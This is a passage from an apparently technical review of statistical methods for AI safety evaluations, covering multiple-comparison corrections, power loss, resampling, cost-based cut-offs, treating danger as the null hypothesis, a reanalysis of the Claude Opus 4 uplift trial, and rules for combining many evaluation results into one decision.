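Benjamini–Yekutieli flagged less than Bonferroni here, even though its guarantee is weaker. The share of flagged results that are false can never exceed 1, so the false discovery rate can never exceed the family-wise error rate. Bonferroni therefore limits both under any dependence, and it can be the better choice when real changes are few. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated 20,000 studies of an app with 20 outcomes, of which the app truly improved three. Each test had 81% power on its own. Benjamini–Yekutieli found an average of 1.0 of the three real effects, while the usual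 power formula gives about 1.3 for Bonferroni. The review recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for outcomes that are independent or positively related.

Positive dependence is usually plausible in evaluation suites. When several tests use the same questions or transcripts, an unlucky sample shifts many results in the same direction. Some safety metrics could be exceptions. If a model refuses more often in one run by chance, it will look better on misuse and worse on unhelpful refusals.

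Benjamini–Hochberg also has a weakness for system cards, because the cut-off for one result depends on how many others are significant. Suppose the developer adds 20 capability benchmarks to the family, and the new model has improved on all of them with tiny p-values. The fifth regression, at 0.03, now ranks 25th out of 40. Its cut-off rises to 25 × 0.05/40 = 0.031, so it becomes an alarm. Safety regressions and capability gains should therefore be in separate families, unless the claim concerns both.

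### Resampling when evaluations share items

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, so they are stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that evaluations usually test every model on the same items, which makes comparisons between models correlated. Resampling methods estimate that correlation from the data and correct only as much as needed.

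The 60-metric behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 would suit this approach, because the judge scored the same transcripts on every metric. With scores for two models on each of about 2,100 scenarios, a developer could proceed like this:

1. For each scenario, flip a coin. On heads, swap the two models' labels on all 60 scores at once.
2. Recalculate the 60 differences between the models, each divided by its standard error, and write down the largest.
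3. Repeat this several thousand times. Since the labels are now random, these maxima show how large the biggest difference gets by chance alone.
4. Take the value that only 5% of the maxima exceed, and flag every real difference beyond it.

The swap moves all 60 scores of a scenario together, so the shuffled data keep any correlation between the metrics. This is Westfall and Young's permutation method. Their full version then removes the flagged metrics and repeats the test on the rest, which loosens the cut-off in the same way as Holm's method. Romano and Wolf's method works down the list similarly, but Arawjo implements it with a bootstrap, which draws scenarios at random with replacement instead of swapping labels.

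The gain depends on how strongly the metrics are correlated. If the 60 metrics consisted of ten groups of six identical ones, Bonferroni would still require a p-value of 0.0008, while resampling would in effect require about 0.005, without anyone needing to know the groups. A test with 80% power before correction would then have about 50% power with resampling, compared with 29% with Bonferroni. For 60 evaluations with entirely separate questions, there would be almost no gain.

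Resampling needs the score for every item. A reader who has only the averages and intervals in a system card can calculate approximate p-values and apply Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg, but cannot work out how the metrics were correlated.

### What a correction costs in power

A stricter cut-off makes a test miss more real effects. A test has 80% power at the 5% level when its results average about 2.80 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the cut-off plus the 0.84 needed for 80% of results to exceed it. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the cut-off to 3.02 standard errors. The average result is now below the cut-off, so power drops to 41%.

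| Comparisons in the family | Power of a test that has 80% on its own | Trials needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 times as many |
| 10 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 41% | 1.9 |
| 60 | 29% | 2.2 |
| 180 | 20% | 2.6 |

The first few comparisons add the most to the number of trials needed. Tripling the family from 60 to 180 comparisons raises that number by only about 15%.

Safety evaluations often start with less than 80% power. In the earlier example of a model whose true rate of false claims rises from 10% to 15%, a test with 400 trials per model detects the rise 57% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 60 metrics, it detects the rise about 11% of the time. If the old model made 40 false claims, the new one would have to make 73 before the developer flagged it, compared with 59 without the correction.

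Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the loss of power depends on the other results. If four results pass, as in the 20-evaluation example, the effective cut-off is 0.01, and a test that would have 80% power on its own has about 59% power. Whether a developer should accept any loss of power for a safety alarm depends on how it weighs false alarms against misses.

Readers who call a difference real only when two 95% intervals do not overlap are unknowingly applying a correction. The 0.6% level given earlier for this rule follows from how standard errors combine. If two independent scores have the same standard error s, their intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s, so the gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference (p ≈ 0.006). That is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons. In the 20 evaluations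 above, this rule flags two results and narrowly misses a third, which adds a fifth possible headline.

The overlap rule becomes stricter still when both models answer the same questions. Hard questions lower both scores, so much of the uncertainty cancels in the difference between them, but the separate intervals don't reflect this. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, intervals that just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of about 0.0001. A reader who then also discounts the result because the suite contains many tests is correcting twice.

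### Corrections in the evaluation literature

In much of AI research, the choice of correction rarely comes up because few papers report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially modified language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 16% includes papers that only gave error bars, so the share that tested a difference may be lower. The figure covers research benchmarks, and the share may be higher or lower for system cards.

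Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate a standard error for a model's score and how to compare two models question by question. Several 2026 papers extend this to many comparisons.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions, 2,000 times. When all six pairs were compared without correction, at least one difference was falsely significant in 19.2% of the simulations. Independent tests would have given about 26%, so sharing questions reduced the rate. Bonferroni correction lowered it to 4.2%, and a single test of all four models gave 5.2%. On real data from six small open models and 1,497 questions, five of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it, with Bonferroni and Holm agreeing.

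Corrections make less difference when the gaps are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. A comparison counted as unresolved if the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved without a correction and 14 with Bonferroni, which multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11. Every gap of more than five percentage points that was significant without a correction remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

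Kotawala also measured how many fewer questions a developer needs when it compares models question by question (a paired analysis) instead of treating their scores as independent. The median reduction was a factor of 2.15. A Bonferroni correction over 40 comparisons increases the number of questions needed by about the same factor, so on these benchmarks a developer that switches to a paired analysis can typically apply the correction without adding questions.

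*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that compares every pair of models in a results table, including pairs the user doesn't plan to report, and applies a Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the comparisons. In a reanalysis of nine models from 2024 or earlier on the MMLU knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 pairs. The gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, on a test with 14,042 questions.

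The library reports adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. Holm multiplies the smallest of 20 p-values by 20, the next by 19, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, Holm raises it to match. In the 20-evaluation example, 0.001 becomes 0.02 and 0.004 becomes 0.076. All three non-significant gaps in the MMLU ranking had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because Holm raised the lower values.

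### Which procedures hold up in small samples

Many safety evaluations have a few dozen items, and the approximations behind statistical tests can fail at that size. Arawjo tested eleven strategies, including no correction, on simulated evaluations with between 15 and 1,000 items. The simulations compared every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 models, with 500 runs for each combination of settings, on pass/fail scores, continuous scores and five-point ratings. For pass/fail scores, five of the procedures gave these results:

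| Procedure | Family-wise error rate, 15 items | 50 items | 1,000 items | How often it separated the best model from all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 0.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 0.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 1.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 22.9% |

Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer stayed below 5% at every sample size and for every type of score. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's for comparisons between all pairs of models. If models A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so at least one of the two remaining null hypotheses must be false and the next cut-off can be looser. This logic does not help with 60 different metrics for one pair of models, because a change in one metric implies nothing about another.

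Westfall–Young exceeded its error-rate limit with 50 pass/fail items. Romano–Wolf exceeded its limit on real benchmark data with only ten items, reaching an error rate of 7.8%. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer for pass/fail data if any model has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. Many safety evaluations meet this condition because the behaviour they look for may occur once or twice in hundreds of trials.

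The choice among these procedures has little effect on power. In the last column of the table, Bonferroni is less than two percentage points below the best of them. Sample size matters far more. In a demonstration with real data, Arawjo compared eight prompts (28 pairs) for a small model. Corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of random draws of 20 items and in 97% of draws of 80. These tests all compare several models or prompts on one evaluation, so the gains from resampling could be larger or smaller for a release, which compares a few models on many evaluations.

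### Testing behaviours as they turn up

The procedures described so far assume a fixed list of tests. When an AI model searches for problems in another model, the list grows during the search. Madras and colleagues studied such searches, in which a language model proposes patterns such as "the target writes longer recipes for this dish in French than in English" and judges whether they hold. The researchers checked each claimed pattern with 100 new queries. Across five tasks with text and images, the methods had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. The searching models had treated a few striking examples as evidence of a general tendency.

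The remedy was to use half the queries for searching and the other half for fresh tests of whatever the search had found, then apply a correction called e-BH, which uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. A researcher can multiply e-values from successive batches of data, which is like betting the whole payout again each time, and can continue or stop testing at any point.

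As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, e-BH sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and flags the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kα). It limits the false discovery rate under any dependence without the extra factor in Benjamini–Yekutieli, but its thresholds are high. With 20 tests and α = 0.05, flagging one result requires an e-value of at least 400, and flagging four requires at least 100 for each. A p-value of 0.001 converts to an e-value of at most 53 under the standard formula that Madras and colleagues use, so e-BH would flag none of the 20 evaluations.

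In the DISCO paper's experiments, e-BH brought false discovery rates down to around the 10% target, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. Part of that loss arises because e-BH requires a maximum number of hypotheses in advance and corrects for all of them, even if the search tests fewer. DISCO corrects only for the hypotheses it actually tested. To keep this valid, it stops testing a pattern once the evidence reaches a fixed level or after a set number of rounds. In its basic form, it also gives the model that chooses the next pattern only a coarse grade of the evidence so far. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same error limit.

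A developer that tests one snapshot after another faces a similar problem, because it has to react to each result before the next arrives. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a procedure called SAFFRON for sequential tests. SAFFRON starts with an error budget and uses up some of it on each plausible finding. It estimates how many null hypotheses were true from the number of large p-values so far, and adjusts the cut-off to keep the estimated false discovery rate below its limit.

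### When the p-values themselves are wrong

All the corrections based on p-values assume that each p-value is valid before correction. Evaluation data often violate this assumption because questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. In simulations with grouped questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* found that the true standard error of a model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one. If a developer understated the standard errors of its comparisons by a factor of 1.4, a Bonferroni correction for 20 independent tests would leave a 47% chance of at least one false positive instead of the intended 5%.

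The grouping of questions can also matter more than the number of tests. Kotawala examined nine gaps between neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Four gaps were unresolved both with and without a Bonferroni correction, but six were unresolved after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

Biased AI judges also cause false positives. If a judge prefers longer answers and the new model writes longer answers, the model's scores will shift even when the behaviour being measured has not, and adding transcripts makes that shift more statistically significant. Arawjo simulated judges with such biases and found that ordinary tests flagged about 15% of comparisons in which nothing had changed, instead of the intended 5%. Using a random sample of human ratings to estimate and subtract the judge's error brought the rate back to about 5%. Arawjo advises at least 30 human ratings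 per model for each measure.

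## False alarms, missed dangers and the choice of null hypothesis

All the standard corrections make it harder to announce an effect. In a drug trial, that effect is usually a benefit, and the company announcing it wants to sell the drug, so the correction protects patients from false claims that a drug works. In an example from the FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a useless drug that needs to succeed on only one of ten independent measures has about a 22% chance of appearing to work if no correction is made.

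In a safety evaluation, a statistically significant result is usually a warning of danger. Correcting for multiple comparisons then protects the developer from false alarms but makes missed dangers more likely, and the public may suffer much of the resulting harm.

In *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), EMEA, the European medicines agency of the time, applies the usual corrections when a company wants to claim a safety advantage for its drug. When many tests serve only to flag possible risks, however, EMEA calls a correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety" and considers a large difference in harmful effects a cause for concern whatever its p-value. It accepts that this leaves the rate of false alarms uncontrolled, and that experts have to judge each flag by what they already know about the drug.

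### The case for correcting alarms

The argument for a correction begins with how often false alarms occur. With the 78% chance of at least one false regression among 60 independent metrics, a developer that acted on every flag would be reacting to random variation after most harmless releases. False alarms are a stronger reason for correction after a minor update than after a new generation of models.

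False alarms also waste effort, as they did in genetics. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, recall that from about the 1980s to the early 2000s, researchers tested individual candidate genes for links to disease, and few of their findings held up. When studies began to test millions of genetic variants at once, the field adopted a p-value cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Researchers accepted that this cut-off would miss many real effects because they had chased so many false leads.

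For an AI developer, a false alarm is expensive if it delays a release but often cheap if it only means rerunning an automated evaluation. Suppose a developer flags any regression with a one-sided p-value (one that counts only differences in the worrying direction) below 0.10, then reruns the flagged evaluations on an equal number of new scenarios with the same cut-off. Both runs will flag an unchanged metric only 1% of the time. If a metric has a real problem that an ordinary test would catch half the time, both runs will flag it 56% of the time, whereas a single test with the same 1% rate of false alarms would catch it only 36% of the time. If 5% of metrics have a real problem, the reruns add about 13% to the amount of testing.

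False alarms may also teach people to ignore real ones. The textbook chapter *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* explains the two kinds of error with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers first respond to a wolf that isn't there and then ignore one that is. Staff who have investigated ten false regressions in a row may well ignore the eleventh, even if it is real. How much this matters depends on how many real problems the correction would itself hide, which the worked example below estimates.

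### Rothman's objection and its critics

The best-known argument against correcting is Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman, an epidemiologist, objected to the "universal null hypothesis", the assumption that chance is the default explanation for everything a study observes. He argued that nature follows regular laws, so researchers should expect to find real relationships in their data. In his view, corrections reduce false positives only by hiding some of those relationships, and scientists who are too afraid of false leads will miss important findings. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, also argued that concern about multiple comparisons was unwarranted.

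Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that false positives can occur even when not every null hypothesis is true. With only two true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is about twice the intended level. This seems right, and it also applies to a new model in which some behaviours have changed and others have not.

Rothman's more practical point still holds despite this reply. As Pawitan and Sjölander describe it, he rejects the idea that nobody would want to investigate something that chance could explain. Safety staff investigate flags because they don't yet know the explanation, and they lose the opportunity to find it if a correction means they never look at a regression.

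Three further arguments against correcting are common:

- Misses cost more than false alarms. This is plausible for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but less so for a small change in warmth. Frane argues that the proper way to reduce misses is a larger sample, not a looser cut-off. A developer can often follow that advice for automated tests, but it is much harder to follow for trials with human participants.
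- Each test asks its own question. As Rubin's argument about families showed, this is correct for a claim about one particular test. It does not help a reader who scans 60 metrics and reports whichever one looks worst.
- Corrections punish thorough testing. Perneger, in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, considers it the method's main weakness that the meaning of a finding depends on how many other tests somebody ran. A developer that runs 60 tests instead of 20 would indeed need stronger evidence for each alarm. Frane answers that the choice of family is a matter of judgement, but not an arbitrary one, and that few statisticians would correct a study's main test for a set of minor follow-ups.

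In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) consider it misleading to skip corrections when a study searches through many weak possibilities. They also argue that a Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are very rare and false positives do far more harm than misses, so that everyone affected would accept very low power. Anyone who insists on one method for every case is making an assumption about the harm from each kind of error, usually without stating it, and the rest of the dispute is easier to judge when that assumption is written down.

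### A worked example

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 comparisons over many releases, in suites of 20. The new model has a real problem in 5% of the comparisons, and an ordinary test at the 5% level has 50% power to detect it.

| | 5% cut-off | Bonferroni cut-off for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged, out of 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Real problems missed, out of 50 | 25 | 43 |
| False flags, out of 950 | 47.5 | 2.4 |
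| Share of flags that are real | 34% | 75% |
| Share of real problems missed | 50% | 86% |

Misses increase because the Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 3.02. A problem that a test had a 50% chance of detecting at the usual cut-off produces an average result of 1.96 standard errors, and only 14% of its results exceed 3.02.

The table counts false flags in both directions. If staff look only at apparent regressions, there are half as many false flags, and the share of flags that are real is 51% without the correction and 86% with it. The misses stay the same.

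Someone who sees only the flags will prefer the corrected list, because three out of four are real. But the correction that removes 45 false flags also drops 18 real problems from the list. It is worthwhile only if missing a real problem is less than about 2.5 times as bad as raising a false flag, or 1.3 times if only apparent regressions count.

The example also gives a rough answer to the worry about ignored alarms. If staff became so tired of false flags that they ignored 70% of the uncorrected ones at random, they would still investigate 7.5 real problems, slightly more than the corrected list contains. The correction would help them find more problems only if they ignored a larger share than that. However, staff may not ignore flags at random, and they could be quicker to dismiss the ones that would delay a release.

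### A cut-off based on costs

We can find the best cut-off by comparing the expected losses from the two errors. Let x be a metric's result in standard errors, with higher values more worrying. On average, x is 0 if nothing has changed and d if there is a real problem. Let π be the share of metrics with a real problem, M the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm.

Flagging a result is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

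P(real | x) × M > P(not real | x) × F

With normally distributed results, x is exp(dx − d²/2) times as likely when there is a real problem as when there isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior odds, π/(1 − π), to give the odds that the problem is real. The condition becomes

π/(1 − π) × exp(dx − d²/2) > F/M

and solving for x gives the cut-off:

x > d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − π)/π × F/M]

In the worked example, d is 1.96 and π is 5%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.98 + ln(1.9)/1.96, or about 1.31 standard errors. That corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, and the developer would miss 26% of real problems instead of 50%. The table shows how the p-value cut-off changes with the other assumptions, for problems of the same size:

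| Share of metrics with a real problem | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A cut-off of 0.75 would flag even metrics on which the new model did slightly better than the old one. A test that calls for such a cut-off is too weak to provide reassurance, and the developer should investigate the behaviour whatever the score. The much stricter Bonferroni cut-off for 20 tests would be the best choice in the worked example only if a false alarm were nearly three times as bad as a miss. This fits Greenland and Hofman's description of when such a correction is justified.

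The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so adding fifty tests of warmth doesn't change the cut-off for a biology test. This answers Perneger's complaint. The number matters indirectly if the extra tests are speculative, because a smaller share of them will have real problems and each will need stronger evidence. It also matters if staff have time to follow up only five flags per release. They should then choose the five with the highest expected harm if ignored, rather than the five with the smallest p-values.

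Nobody knows the base rate or the losses from each kind of error exactly. A developer could estimate the base rate from how many past flags reappeared on a rerun, but estimates of the harm from missing a catastrophic capability are mostly guesswork. The formula is still useful for checking whether a proposed cut-off implies something absurd. Different people will also enter different losses, because a delayed release hurts the developer, while other people may suffer the consequences of a miss. A cut-off that minimises the developer's losses may therefore be too strict for everyone else.

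### Making danger the null hypothesis

So far the null hypothesis has been that nothing is wrong. When developers test for dangerous capabilities, however, they often want to show that a model is safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that Google DeepMind would typically use its dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model cannot do enough to cause severe harm, and so needs no special safeguards. They call this an "inability" safety case. Here the positive finding is that the model is safe, so a false positive means wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe.

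Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test for dangerous capabilities. It treats a low score on a rule-out evaluation as showing that the model lacks the capability, and a high score on a rule-in evaluation, which is harder, as showing that the model has it. Most of the weapons and autonomy evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were rule-out evaluations.

A lack of alarms does not rule out danger. Fleming makes the same point about medicine in *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials*. To establish that a drug is safe, researchers need data good enough to exclude an unacceptable level of risk, and failing to find excess risk is not enough.

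The null hypothesis should be that the model is dangerous, and the developer has to reject it. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at some task at least 20% of the time. The developer runs the task ten times and the model always fails. A model with a true success rate of 20% would do this about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the developer cannot rule out danger at the 5% level. To do so, the developer would need to see 14 failures in a row. With 50 attempts, it could rule out danger even if the model succeeded five times.

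The choice of null hypothesis affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, a small test rarely raises an alarm, so a developer that does little testing gets a clean report. Making danger the null hypothesis gives the developer a reason to run more trials, because a small test rarely clears a model.

### When every test must pass

A developer may run ten rule-out tests, each for a different dangerous capability. If it declares the model safe only when the model passes all ten at the 5% level, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for a buyer of upholstery fabric who accepts a fabric only if it meets separate standards for properties such as strength, colour and fire resistance.

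The null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in at least one of ten ways, each with its own test. Suppose it is dangerous in the seventh way. It then has at most a 5% chance of passing the seventh test, so its chance of passing all ten, which it must do to be declared safe, is also at most 5%. The same reasoning applies whichever danger is real and however strongly the tests depend on one another.

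Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in at least one way (a union), and rejecting it requires a pass on every test (an intersection). The risk of false assurance comes closest to 5% when the model is only just dangerous in one way and clearly safe in the other nine. The risk is lower if the model is dangerous in several ways, because it would have to pass several tests that it should fail.

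Now suppose the ten tests all measure the same capability, and the developer declares the model safe if it passes any one of them. A model at the danger level has ten chances to get lucky. If the tests are independent, false assurance can reach

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A developer that wanted to rely on any single pass would have to correct for this, for example by testing each at the 0.5% level. According to EMEA, a company needs a correction if it can pick the most favourable of several results, but not if it must succeed on all of them, because then it has no choice to make.

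Requiring a model to pass every test means that many safe models fail. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes them all only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The other 65% of the time, the developer adds safeguards or runs more tests that the model didn't need. The pass rate is higher if the tests tend to pass and fail together, and can be lower if they don't. EMEA warns that in the worst case the separate chances of failure add up, which here would total 100%, so a safe model would never pass.

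For a safe model to have a 90% chance of passing all ten independent tests, it must pass each one about 99% of the time. For typical tests, that takes about 1.8 times as many trials. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests requires a similar increase, but here the extra trials reduce false alarms instead of misses.

The guarantee also depends on each test having a 5% error rate, but many rule-out thresholds are simply scores. On the long virology tasks for Opus 4, for example, a score below 50% counted as ruling out the capability. A model whose scores average 50% will fall below that line about half the time. Requiring a pass on nine other tests doesn't help if the model easily passes those, so the risk of false assurance is still about 50%. A threshold needs a margin for chance, and the margin should be wider when the test has fewer trials.

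### Approving one option out of many

Sometimes a developer wants to find one acceptable version of a model among several, rather than clear one model of several dangers. It might test ten snapshots, or ten settings of a safety filter, and release the best one that passes. Each unacceptable version has its own chance of passing by luck, so the developer needs to correct for multiple comparisons even though the null hypothesis is that a version is dangerous.

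*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops such a procedure for companies that want to release some AI answers without human review. One AI model writes an answer, another scores it, and the first may revise it if the score is too low. The company chooses the passing score and the number of attempts. Each combination is a candidate rule, and the null hypothesis for each is that its error rate among released answers is at or above the company's tolerance.

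Human experts grade a sample of the answers that the rules would have released. For each rule, Cho and Sun calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate equalled the tolerance. A rule with no graded answers gets a p-value of 1, so a lack of data can never lead to approval. They then apply a weighted version of Holm's procedure, which limits the chance of approving even one bad rule, and choose the approved rule that automates the most work.

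Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the experts find no errors. To approve a single rule with at most a 5% risk of being wrong, they would have to grade 59 answers. With ten candidate rules and a plain Bonferroni correction, they would need 104 answers per rule, which is less than twice as many.

In a test on questions about financial reports, also with a 5% tolerance, the share of work that the method automated rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts graded more answers. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores from the AI checker, either exceeded the tolerance or automated at most 1.3% of the work. The method approved almost nothing at first and more as evidence accumulated, as a procedure should when its null hypothesis is danger. Its guarantee applies only if the AI models stay fixed, so a developer that retrained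 its model would have to collect new evidence.

### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. In 2025 Anthropic ran one for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for a biological-weapons scenario. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

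The control group averaged 25% (± 13%), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13%). Anthropic reports the ratio as 2.53. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would mean acceptable risk, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule out the need for "ASL-3" safeguards, the company's stricter set of protections.

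Although the ratio of 2.53 is below 2.8, whether this was excessive caution depends on the uncertainty in the ratio. The system card doesn't define the ± in its account of the trial. If the ±13 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, each average has a standard error of 13/1.96 = 6.6 points.

If the true ratio is r, the score of the Opus 4 group minus r times the control group's score should be zero, apart from chance. The 95% interval therefore contains every r for which

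|63 − 25r| ≤ 13 × √(1 + r²)

The right-hand side grows with r because r multiplies any error in the control group's score. Solving for r gives an interval from 1.6 to 5.4. The data are compatible both with a ratio well inside the acceptable range and with one above the level that Anthropic considered a significant additional risk.

The other common meanings of ± give different intervals but the same conclusion. The last column shows how often a ratio this low or lower would occur by chance if the true ratio were exactly 2.8.

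| Meaning of ± | 95% interval for the ratio | p-value for the null hypothesis that the ratio is at least 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between people, with nine per group | 1.8 to 3.9 | 0.29 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.6 to 5.4 | 0.36 |
| Standard error | 1.0 upwards, with no upper limit | 0.43 |

All of these p-values are far above 0.05, so "not ruled out" was the right reading. They are approximate, because averages from such small groups may not be normally distributed. A calculation designed for small samples would widen the intervals.

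The choice of null hypothesis determines what this trial could have found. Both cases below use the middle row and keep the control group's score as it was. If the null hypothesis had been that the ratio was at most 2.8, even a score of 100% in the Opus 4 group would have fallen just short of significance at the 5% level, so the trial could not have raised an alarm. If the null hypothesis had instead been that the model was dangerous, Opus 4 would have been cleared only if its group had scored about 38% or less, a ratio of 1.5.

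That standard is demanding for a safe model, since even one that gave people no help at all would have had about a one in four chance of not being cleared. If the true ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio was below 2.8. Few developers could run such a trial before a release, so a model this close to the limit will nearly always remain in doubt.

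Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had the dangerous capability. Its other reasons for concern included higher scores on the virology tasks and warnings from outside experts who had tested the model.

Sonnet 4 is harder to judge. Its group scored 42% (± 11%), a ratio of 1.70, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the stricter safeguards. If ± again means the half-width of a 95% interval, the null hypothesis that the true ratio is at least 2.8 has a p-value of about 0.07, so the trial alone narrowly fails to rule it out at the 5% level. The group had also used an earlier snapshot, which was probably less capable than the released model. The decision therefore rested partly on other evidence, such as Deloitte's expert testing, which found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly below Opus 4.

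## Rules for turning many results into one decision

A suite-level decision rule maps all the results together to one action, such as added safeguards or a delay. To choose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, for example, Anthropic had to combine results from an uplift trial, expert testing and a set of automated evaluations. Any developer with a large suite has a similar task, and even a harmless model will normally cross a few thresholds.

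*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to settle who will use the results, and for which decision, before they design any test. It matters, for example, whether the results will produce an automatic verdict or go to experts for analysis. This advice comes from practical work on cybersecurity evaluations, and nobody has tested it experimentally.

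### Comparing the rules on 20 evaluations

The simplest rule is to act if any evaluation crosses its threshold. Other rules require at least k evaluations, a majority, or all of them to cross. A developer can also go through the evaluations in a fixed order and stop at the first one that doesn't cross, or rerun every evaluation that crosses and act only if a rerun crosses too. Another option is to leave the decision to named people, whose error rates nobody can calculate in advance.

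Suppose a suite has 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing is wrong. A broad danger raises every evaluation's chance of crossing to 30%. A narrow danger affects only one evaluation, which then crosses 90% of the time, while the other 19 stay at 5%. If every evaluation crosses with probability p, the chance of at least k crossings is

Σ C(20, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(20 − j), summed from j = k to j = 20

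| Act if | False alarms | Broad dangers detected | Narrow dangers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation crosses | 64% | 99.9% | 96% |
| At least 2 cross | 26% | 99% | 58% |
| At least 3 cross | 7.5% | 96% | 23% |
| At least 4 cross | 1.6% | 89% | 6% |
| A majority (11 or more) cross | Almost 0 | 1.7% | Almost 0 |
| All 20 cross | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| The first in a fixed order crosses | 5% | 30% | 90% if it affects the first evaluation, otherwise 5% |
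| Any crosses a stricter 0.25% cut-off | 4.9% | 61% | 57% |
| Any crosses, and crosses again on a rerun | 4.9% | 85% | 82% |

(The row with the stricter cut-off, a Bonferroni correction, assumes normally distributed results.)

The "any" rule detects nearly every danger, but it also raises an alarm for most harmless releases. If one release in 20 contained a narrow danger, an alarm under this rule would raise the probability of danger from 5% to only 7%. An alarm confirmed by a rerun would raise it to 47%.

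Requiring three crossings removes most of the false alarms and still catches 96% of broad dangers. It catches only 23% of narrow ones, because two unaffected evaluations usually have to cross by chance as well. A counting rule is therefore reasonable for detecting a general tendency to deceive users, which should affect many tests of honesty, but poorly suited to detecting a single dangerous skill, which may appear only on the one evaluation that measures it.

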